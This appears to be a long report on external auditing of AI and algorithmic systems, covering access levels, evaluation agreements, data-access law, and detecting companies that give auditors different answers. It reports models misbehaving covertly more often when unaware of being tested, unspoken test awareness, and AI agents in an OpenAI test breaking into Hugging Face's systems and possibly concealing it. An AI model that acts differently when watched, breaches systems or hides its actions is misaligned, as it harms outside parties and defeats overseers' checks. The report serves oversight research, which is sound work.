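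Casper and colleagues conclude that closer scrutiny requires deeper access, and that every audit should state what access the auditors had. They add that a weak audit can do harm by making people trust a system they shouldn't.

The argument is strongest for rare and extreme failures, which are the main concern in tests for catastrophic risk. A group's error rate is an average over ordinary cases, so testers can put an upper limit on it using a random sample of real cases, without having to rule out every individual failure.

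Access to a model's internals can still add evidence. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Outputs can only supply examples of equal treatment. It would be stronger evidence against pandering if nobody could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal. An auditor could run the same check for race or dialect. But activations that reveal a user's dialect don't show that the model gives that user worse answers, which a paired test would measure more directly.

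### Trade secrets and privacy

Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for some questions, such as whether a product gives different answers to different groups, but input/output auditing doesn't help an auditor who needs to find the cause.

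Companies also object that auditors could leak trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run analyses on a company's own computers without being able to copy the weights, or can work on its premises under confidentiality rules. They add that employees may be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They concede that some information would let an outsider reconstruct parts of a model, and suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

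Black-box access carries risks too. Goyal, Cen and Ho note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to copy a model's abilities into another model. Trade secrecy is therefore a reason to control access at every level, not to limit testers to a model's outputs.

The privacy objection is harder to answer, because training data, logs and outcome records describe real people. Keeping the weights on a company's servers doesn't protect their privacy. But the auditor often needs only a few totals, such as the two counts used to calculate a false negative rate. The company could supply these without revealing any names, but the auditor would then have to trust the company's counts or check a sample of the records.

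*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access provides evidence about the specific system, works with any type of model and lets auditors try situations that haven't come up yet. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to reflect the system's behaviour in practice, but this holds only if the auditor gets the same system as everyone else and the system doesn't behave differently during tests. The minimum for any informative audit can still be too little for a rigorous one, so the two papers are compatible.

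### Models that notice they are being tested

Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI for deception, gives a newer reason to examine a model's internals in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). It argues that auditors should now assume that models can recognise tests and that this affects the results.

In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of o3, one of the company's older models. When the researchers removed the model's remarks about being tested, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate experiment, they added such remarks and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers with ordinary black-box access cannot edit a model's reasoning.

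A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic studied the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

Apollo wants outside auditors to have the model's unedited reasoning and activations, permission to fine-tune it, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a company can suppress a model's sense of being tested, Apollo says auditors should be able to do so too.

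Apollo is concerned with loss of control, meaning AI that operates outside anyone's control, rather than errors that affect particular groups. It also does this kind of testing itself, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Bias tests may need less access, since Vohra and Ravikiran disguised their comparison with access to outputs alone. The case for access to internals will become stronger if models learn to recognise disguised tests. That case doesn't apply to a conventional credit score, which can't recognise a test.

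### What more access adds

Goyal and colleagues simulated audits to compare the value of deeper access with that of more queries and more computing power. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into yes and no, on artificial data with five features per case, including group membership. They penalised the demographic parity gap when training some classifiers and rewarded it when training others, so the true gaps varied widely.

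Neural networks served as auditors, each estimating a classifier's parity gap from a set of 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses. The networks trained on 1,155 classifiers and then assessed 253 new ones. At the lowest level of access, they received only yes-or-no answers. Higher levels added the raw score and then the classifier's three hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output.

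| What the auditor got more of | Reduction in the average error of the estimated gap |
| --- | --- |
| Queries | 0.04 to 0.10, for networks with at least 10,000 parameters |
| Computing power (a larger network) | 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries |
| Access to scores and internals | 0.01 to 0.03 |

A reduction of 0.10 means that the estimate is ten percentage points closer to the true gap on average. Deeper access adds little because a parity gap is the difference between two averages of the system's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. The main difficulty is sampling error. If an auditor simply compares selection rates of *p*₁ and *p*₂, using *n* random queries per group, the estimated gap will typically be off by about

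0.8 × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ *n*}

When both groups' rates are near 50%, the estimated difference between them is typically off by about 8 percentage points with 50 queries per group and 1.6 points with 1,250. Access to the model's weights doesn't reduce the error that comes from sampling only 50 people.

Access mattered much more in an experiment on dishonest developers. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers and simulated a developer who answers a query with the response to a different case. The other case had the opposite result, similar confidence and, as far as possible, similar features. The auditor had to tell honest responses from swapped ones, and its score was the probability that it rated a random swapped response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5.

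When the auditor saw only yes or no, the score stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the network. On average, seeing the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 is better than guessing but far from reliable. A careless developer who simply substituted the nearest cases with the opposite result was much easier to catch, because those cases tended to be borderline and the auditor could identify nearly all of them from their raw scores.

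In a third experiment, an auditor tried to detect whether four large language models were lying. Access to one hidden layer helped a lot, and access to more layers added very little. With 100 conversations and one hidden layer, the auditor scored 0.92, slightly better than with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers (0.90). But with the most data and access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on other kinds. For some kinds, deeper access made detection worse, perhaps because the auditor had learned details specific to the lies in its training.

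The fairness experiment differs greatly from a real audit. A hiring screen reads whole résumés rather than five numbers, and no real auditor can practise on more than a thousand similar systems whose gaps are already known. The reported reductions also compare the best of 64 runs at each setting. Most importantly, the experiment tested for a parity gap, which isn't an error rate. The simulated auditor never needed to know which answers were correct, so the experiment can't show that outputs alone are enough to identify whom a system wrongly rejects.

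### A fault that needed health records

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found a serious fault in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Most of the usual tests would have missed it. At the hospital they worked with, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration, and the program prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th percentile.

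The hospital supplied records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the program's inputs and scores, knew what it was designed to predict, and could see patients' later costs and health. Their figures also show what an auditor with less information would have found.

| Information | What it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Scores for two patients who differ only in race | No difference, because race was not an input |
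| Selection rates | Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those in the top 3% |
| Later costs | Black and white patients with the same score cost roughly the same |
| Design information | The program predicted medical costs, not illness |
| Health records | At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8 |

An auditor who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the program favoured Black patients. Examining the weights would have helped little, since the program accurately predicted cost, as its designers intended. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably because Black patients had less access to care or less trust in it. The predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were.

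An alert auditor would have had reason to suspect this from the design information, but would have needed health records to confirm the problem and measure its size. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of the top 3% from 17.7% to 46.5%.

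They also trained their own models to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. The model that predicted flare-ups was worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. A hospital that wants both to save money and to help the sickest patients has to decide how much each goal matters.

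Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores.

Diagnosis counts are an imperfect measure of health. People who see doctors less often may have unrecorded illnesses, which would make the true gap larger. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

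A 2026 review, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, notes that the findings come from one program at one medical centre and may not apply elsewhere. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the published study didn't name the program or its developer, and that eight large insurers declined to comment on the results. But predicting cost was standard practice in the industry, so other programs could easily have had the same fault.

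A hospital that used the program provided the access in this case. An agreement with the deployer may be more useful than one with the developer for finding errors that affect particular groups, because the deployer has the records of what happened to people.

### Showing that a fairer model exists

Sometimes the auditor cannot get the model or most of the data. This is a particular problem at the last step of an American disparate impact case, where the worker has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed. Building an alternative model takes data, expertise and computing power that few workers have. Cen and colleagues describe how a judge might refuse access to both the training data and the model because they are trade secrets.

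They propose showing that a fairer model exists without building it. For any model size and amount of training data, each parity gap has a lowest prediction error (or "loss") that a model can achieve. Plotting these errors against the gaps gives a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model lies well away from the frontier, another model could have a smaller gap and be just as accurate.

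The worker's expert trains small models and varies the penalty for a parity gap, which traces the frontier for small models. The expert then extends it to the size of the employer's model with a formula:

lowest loss at gap Δ = *C*₁ + *C*₂/*N*^*C*₃ + *C*₂/*D*^*C*₄ + *g*(Δ)

Here *N* is the model's size, *D* is the amount of training data, and *g* is a curve with three more constants. Size and data move the frontier up or down without changing its shape, so the shape measured on small models also applies to a large one. The formula has seven constants in all, so seven good small models could be enough, although more would give a better estimate.

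Suppose the employer's hiring screen has a loss of 0.45 and a parity gap of 0.20, and the formula shows that a model of the same size could reach that loss with a gap of 0.12. The worker could then argue that the employer could have cut the gap by eight percentage points without losing accuracy.

For this, the worker needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. That is much less than access to the model itself, but the employer would still have to provide most of this information.

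Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on artificial data, and varied the size of the models but not the amount of data. Several sets of constants fitted their results, so an employer's lawyers could propose a different curve that puts the model closer to the frontier. The researchers don't know whether courts would accept the evidence, but suggest that it could at least support a request for more access. The method also covers only parity gaps, not error rates.

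### Minimum access for each type of error

The table below gives the least access that can reveal each type of error or fault. Finding the cause will usually take more.

| Error or fault | Minimum access | What may remain unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chatbot gives different advice when only the name or dialect changes | Outputs | Which answer is right, and what the name or dialect signals to the model |
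| A system selects one group less often | Outputs for a fair sample of cases, and each person's group | Whether the difference reflects mistakes |
| A face-matching program makes more errors for one group | Outputs, and photos of people whose identity and group are known | How many mistakes staff catch in real use |
| A hiring or credit system wrongly rejects more of one group | Logs, each person's group, and good evidence about the people it rejected | Why it rejects them |
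| A chatbot makes false statements about a person | Outputs from many repeated queries, and the true facts | How often other users see the statements |
| Several companies' systems fail the same people | Outputs from every system on the same cases, with the right answers | Whether the cases are hard or the systems share a weakness |
| Retraining would reverse a decision | Training data and code, or several retrained versions of the model | Which decision is right |
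| A filter, not the model, causes the errors | Outputs with and without the filter | Why the filter blocks those cases |
| A system predicts the wrong thing, such as cost instead of illness | Design documents to raise the suspicion, and independent outcome records to confirm it | Whether the same fault exists at other organisations |
| A company swaps the answers it gives auditors | Scores or internals, unless auditors can compare the answers with those that ordinary users get | Whether the company has faked the internals too |
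| An equally accurate model with a smaller parity gap was possible | Test data, a sample of training data, and the size of the model and its training data | Whether that model would make fewer mistakes about the group |

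## How access is arranged

Anyone can open a chatbot account, but organisations control access to their unreleased models, staff interviews and records of real decisions. To get that access, an outsider needs the organisation's consent or a law that overrides its refusal. Arrangements differ in who decides, what the tester sees, how long the access lasts and who controls publication.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the tester sees | For how long | Who controls publication |
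| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary account or paid interface | The tester, within the company's terms | Outputs, sometimes with probabilities | Until the company closes the account | The tester |
| Company researcher programme | The company picks the applicants | Usually the same, at lower cost | Until the credit runs out | Usually the tester |
| Contracted test | The company | Whatever the contract allows | Set by the contract | Set by the contract, often with company redactions |
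| US government agreement | Both sides, voluntarily | Released and unreleased models, some with fewer safeguards | Before and after release | Not in the announced terms |
| Evaluators inside the company | The company | Internal tools, models and staff | Weeks or months so far | The evaluator, but the company can redact |
| Digital Services Act, vetted researcher | A national regulator | Specified data from a very large platform | Set by the regulator's request | The researcher, who must publish free of charge |
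| AI Act evaluation | The European Commission | A general-purpose model, and source code if requested | As long as the evaluation takes | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |

### Accounts and researcher programmes

With an ordinary account, testers choose the subject, timing and wording of the report, and they test the product the public uses. The paid programming interface, or API, lets them send thousands of prompts automatically and often lets them choose a particular version of the model. But it may leave out the consumer app's hidden instructions, memory and filters. A tester who uses the API and finds a gap between groups should therefore repeat a sample of the prompts in the app.

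Cost limits how much testing account holders can do. At one cent per answer, the 168,000 answers in the 2024 test of names by Salinas, Haim and Nyarko would cost $1,680, and the 14.8 million requests that Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent in 2026 would cost $148,000. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give approved researchers free API credit, which helps small teams. The credit pays for more queries but doesn't give researchers deeper access to the system, and the company decides which projects receive it. A study of salary advice might not qualify for a programme reserved for research on AI safety.

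### Tests that developers commission

Developers can show invited testers much more than they could see through a user account. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three ways its member companies use outside assessors. Assessors may confirm the developer's own results by re-running tests or checking the reasoning. They may test the same safety claims with methods they choose, including attempts to defeat the safeguards. Or they may supplement the company's staff in a specialised field.

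Confirmation is the least useful of these for finding group-specific errors. If the developer never split its results by group, an assessor who repeats the test exactly won't learn anything about groups either. Assessors who bring their own methods could compare groups if their contract allows it. The Frontier Model Forum's report focuses on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and leaves out general performance tests. Developers also decide when to bring in assessors and how much access they get. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that access usually depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

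Some invited testers disclose more about their terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states at the start that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a separate review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. Readers still can't see the missing passages, but they learn whether an outsider who has seen them thinks they matter. Auditors of hiring or credit systems could easily adopt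 the same practice.

### Government agreements

On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) summarises the terms. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Some of the work can take place in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By the time it signed the agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

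Few private testers could match this combination of secret knowledge and early access. But the agreements are about national security, and any product improvements that follow are voluntary. Removing a model's safeguards helps a tester learn what dangerous assistance the model could give, but it also hides any group-specific errors that the safeguards cause. CAISI would have to test the public version as well to find those errors.

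### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He cited banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's staff. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about their release and talk directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledges in the announcement that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy, for part of this work.

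Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive such access. The team had six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto publication, while EconoTimes reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. These can both be true, since the company could remove evidence from a report without being able to block its publication.

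Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first major report after the announcement, an assessment of how quickly Anthropic's AI was improving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR published its estimate, but said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the estimate on trust.

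The banking comparison is also weaker than it sounds, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An embedded team can still learn things in eleven weeks among the staff that no set of prompts would reveal, and it could in principle look for errors that affect particular groups. The announced work with Accenture covers red teaming, safeguards and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended), but the announcement doesn't mention such errors.

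### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The Redwood researcher worked under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

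On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions. These covered the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did, their reasoning, whether they concealed their actions, how they cooperated, and whether the test they were taking had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the quality of the company's own inquiry were out of scope.

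OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and a large archive of the agents' messages, and the investigators spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was also closed to its own researchers. They could ask OpenAI for more data but not retrieve it themselves.

The investigators were originally due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. The company had selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the investigators pointed out gaps. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and provided a much broader set on the last visit. To check whether that set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the archive and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in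 the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor of a hiring screen could similarly check whether the employer's logs include people who are known to have applied.

METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free API credit, mostly to have AI agents read transcripts that were too long for three people to read. METR warns that these agents made errors and that it probably didn't catch all of them.

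The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. It allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the rest. They said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings.

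METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent. Goyal and colleagues cite its terms as a sign that nobody has settled how much authority auditors should have, and note that this was the only external investigation. California's AI safety law didn't require OpenAI to report the incident, because its definition of a critical safety incident was too narrow. The most serious restriction was on scope. OpenAI readily gave the investigators more days and more data, but the list of questions they were allowed to answer stayed the same, so the extra transcripts couldn't help with anything outside it.

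### Secure rooms and protected queries

Researchers who examine decision systems need records about real people, which a company may not be able to share lawfully. One solution is a secure room, which can be a locked office or a restricted computer system. Researchers analyse the records there and take away only results that somebody has checked for personal information. For example, they could calculate a lender's error rates by ethnicity without removing any borrower's file.

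Another solution lets researchers query the records without seeing them. The system adds random noise to each answer to hide whether any particular person is in the data, a method called differential privacy. For a simple count, the noise usually has an average size of 1/ε, where ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy is lost through the answer. At ε = 0.5, the count is off by 2 on average.

That can be too much for a small group. In the earlier hiring example, the screen rejected eight of 16 suitable older applicants. With noise of 2 in either direction, the count would be reported as six or ten, and the miss rate as 38% or 63% instead of 50%. With 800 rejections among 1,600 suitable applicants, the same noise would change the rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Asking more queries doesn't solve this, because each one gives up more privacy. Ten queries at ε = 0.5 add up to a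 total ε of 5, and the data host will usually limit the total. Protected queries therefore suit comparisons between large groups better than a search through small combined groups.

Neither method guarantees that the records are complete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that data it had shared with academic researchers left out about half of its American users. Researchers should ask for a way to check the records against another source before relying on them.

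### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal claim to data from very large online platforms and search engines, those the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get publicly accessible data, such as posts and view counts, directly from the company. For non-public data, a regulator must first approve, or "vet", the researcher for a specific project.

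The vetted route opened on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work and show how they will protect the data. The project must help people understand a systemic risk in the EU or assess a company's response to one. Research on discrimination can qualify because the act's systemic risks include harm to fundamental rights. Applicants apply to the regulator in the country where the platform is established, often Ireland, either directly or through the regulator in their own country. If the application succeeds, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't have the data or because sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way to provide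 suitable data, and the regulator decides whether to amend the request.

The Commission's first enforcement actions on researcher access concerned public data. In October 2025 it reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made public data too hard for researchers to obtain. In December it fined X €120 million for three breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to such data. These cases show that the Commission will act against large companies, but not how well the route to non-public data works.

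Article 40 covers AI that forms part of a designated service, such as the AI Overviews in Google Search or the Grok chatbot on X. A stand-alone chatbot is covered only if the Commission designates it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still considering designation. An employer's hiring screen or a bank's credit score falls outside Article 40. LinkedIn is a designated platform, so a researcher could ask for data on how it distributes job adverts, but the data wouldn't show which applicants an employer's software later rejected.

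### Evaluation powers under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives powers to regulators but not to researchers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules.

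The rules on high-risk systems, which cover AI used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions, are more promising for group-specific errors. National regulators can obtain a system's documentation, the data used to train and test it, and in some circumstances its source code. Public bodies that enforce equality law can also ask for the documentation. If the documentation doesn't show whether a system has broken that law, they can ask the regulator to organise a technical test. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

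Academics and campaign groups can't use these powers directly, but they can gather evidence from outputs or rejected applicants and take it to a body that has them. A credible complaint might persuade a busy regulator to examine that product before others.

### Grading audits and managing their risks

A reader who learns that outsiders "audited" a company doesn't know how much they checked for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear:

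- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends this level as the starting point for advanced AI in general.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider look at how the company operates. The proposal sets it as the near-term goal for the leading developers.
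- AAL-3 would take still less for granted. Auditors don't yet have the techniques or the organisation to achieve it.
- AAL-4, which is also out of reach for now, would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company.

The level describes how far readers can trust the conclusions, not what the auditors looked for. The proposal suggests reaching the higher levels without leaking secrets by showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises, or by having an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

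Companies often cite security as the reason for refusing access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) try to specify the risks behind that objection. They wrote the framework for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, with support from Google, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The framework lists seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, tampering, bypassing of safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. A matrix rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, which range from ordinary queries to training data and computing infrastructure.

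The ratings then guide the choice of precautions. For instance, a company could guard against continuing access by giving a tester a login that expires when the work ends. The framework assigns each precaution to the developer, the evaluator or both. It also calls for shared terms for levels of access, common security standards and regular updates as threats change.

METR disclosed in 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing (METR, 2026).

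Hurel and colleagues cover only private evaluators and closed, advanced general-purpose models, so their framework excludes regulators and specialised products such as hiring screens. The matrix also rates only the dangers of granting access. A company using it should also weigh what testers would miss without access, because refusing will always seem safest if only the dangers are counted.

### Deep access for a few or shallow access for many

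Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and many auditors who are more independent but have limited access. In their simulations, extra queries helped more in measuring a parity gap than seeing the model's internals did, which favours the larger group for that task. They also suggest that a company that won't reveal a model's internals could offer more data or computing power instead. Testers of chatbot advice should usually accept that offer.

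Having many testers also means that more groups get checked. Suppose a chatbot gives bad medical advice in one of 50 dialects. If 40 outside teams each test three dialects chosen at random, with enough prompts to detect the fault, there is about an 8% chance (0.94⁴⁰) that they all miss the affected dialect. A single embedded team that tests ten dialects at random has an 80% chance of missing it. Real teams don't choose at random, and many would pick the same widely spoken dialects, so funders should pay some of them to test the others.

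For decision systems whose error rates depend on the deployer's records, a few researchers with secure access to those records would learn more than any number of outside testers. None of the agreements that AI developers announced in 2026 provides such access.

For chatbots, companies should make broad testing cheap and reserve inside access for questions that outsiders can't answer. An evaluator working inside the company can find out which filter caused a gap that outsiders measured, and whether the system those outsiders tested is the one the public gets.

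## Detecting a company that gives auditors different answers

An auditor who tests a system through its inputs and outputs assumes that it treats other users the same way, but it may not. Some companies offer researchers a separate interface, which may run a different system from the public product. A company may also recognise an auditor's queries by the account, wording or timing, and answer them differently. Or it may answer honestly, then replace the model after the audit. Giving auditors and users different answers is called audit manipulation, or "fairwashing" when the aim is to look fair.

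### How much manipulation has come to light

The clearest case involves Meta's public library, where anyone can search the adverts on its platforms. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts it found. This made it look as if Meta had dealt with the problem, although it had avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

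Other discrepancies may have been accidents. During the 2024 European elections, researchers found that TikTok's research interface and its public app gave different results. Facebook's recommendation algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation. The omission of half of Facebook's American users from its data appears to have been a mistake.

There is more evidence of swapped models among unofficial resellers of AI access. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 services from three resellers that claimed to offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Eleven failed an identity check. On medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A failed check suggests substitution but doesn't prove which model the reseller ran or that it meant to deceive anyone. This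 mainly puts customers at risk, but an auditor who buys cheap access from a reseller could also publish findings about the wrong model.

None of these cases shows a company altering its answers to hide a group-specific error in a hiring, credit or chatbot system. That is weak reassurance, because a company that did this competently would leave no sign in the answers.

### A few changed answers are enough

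Godinot and colleagues treat an audit as a game. The auditor sends a set of cases, and the company passes if the demographic parity gap in its answers is within a fixed tolerance. The company sees the cases first and can change any answer before sending it.

Suppose an auditor submits 400 job applications, half from people under 50 and half from older people, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. The screen passes 100 of the younger applicants and 78 of the older ones, or 50% and 39%, so the company would fail by one point. If it changes two of the older applicants' rejections to passes, their rate rises to 40% and the company passes the audit. In general, it must change at least

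(true gap − tolerance) × number of cases in the smaller group

Unbalanced tests are therefore easier to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were older, each changed answer for an older applicant would move the gap by 2.5 percentage points.

The auditor can include some cases whose real answers are already known, for instance because somebody submitted them as an ordinary customer. If the company changes the answer to one of these "canaries", the auditor catches it. With *k* canaries that the company can't recognise, and *m* changed answers out of *n*, the chance of detection is

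1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*

If a company changes two answers in 400, an auditor with five canaries (questions whose real answers the auditor already knows) has a 2.5% chance of detecting it. With 50 canaries, the chance is 22%. To do better, the auditor needs to know more of the real answers or force the company to change more of them. Access to the system's scores or internals can also help reveal changed answers, but few auditors get it.

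### Comparing the audit interface with the public product

In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove that an auditor with only one source of answers can't detect careful manipulation, however many queries it sends. They propose adding a second source that the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as the product that ordinary users see. The auditor measures the gap between groups through the audit interface, collects the answers users get in matching cases, and counts the mismatches between the two sources.

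The two sources rarely match perfectly. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for sex, while the public application form has only a field for a name. The researchers guessed sex from the last letters of French first names and were right 94.2% of the time. At that accuracy, even an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor should suspect manipulation only if there are more than about 12.

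They simulated a company that changed 32% of women's unfavourable results to favourable ones, enough to pass a single-source audit. They report a 70% chance of detection with 127 of 750 queries used for cross-checking, and near-certain detection with about 340. The 70% figure is rough, since their own formula gives close to 100% for the same inputs.

The auditor must measure the accuracy of the name-guessing method independently, because a company that supplies the figure can understate it and pass off its changed answers as guessing errors. The company must also be unable to tell the auditor's ordinary accounts from those of real customers.

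Auditors who can't see the answers users get can test the company on a private set of cases whose correct answers they know. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this test gives no protection if the company knows the auditor's cases and their correct answers, because it can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate. Even when the cases were private, companies in the paper's simulations could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on how many mistakes the auditor tolerated.

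More test cases solved the problem only when the task was easy. For recognising smiles in photos, the gap that a company could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew to 5,000 cases. For predicting employment from census data, a company could still hide part of the gap, because models make many mistakes on that task even when no one has changed their answers, so the changed answers don't stand out. Hiring and credit decisions are probably closer to the employment task.

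### Testing whether two services run the same model

Chatbots seldom give the same answer twice, so a single mismatch proves little. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares sets of answers instead. The auditor sends about 25 prompts to both services, roughly ten times each, and counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same character.

Suppose two answers from the same service match at 12 positions on average, and two answers from different services match at 8. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2 × 8, or 8. If both services ran the same model, the statistic would be close to zero. To see whether 8 could be due to chance, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic, repeating this many times. If the result is almost never as high as 8, the services differ.

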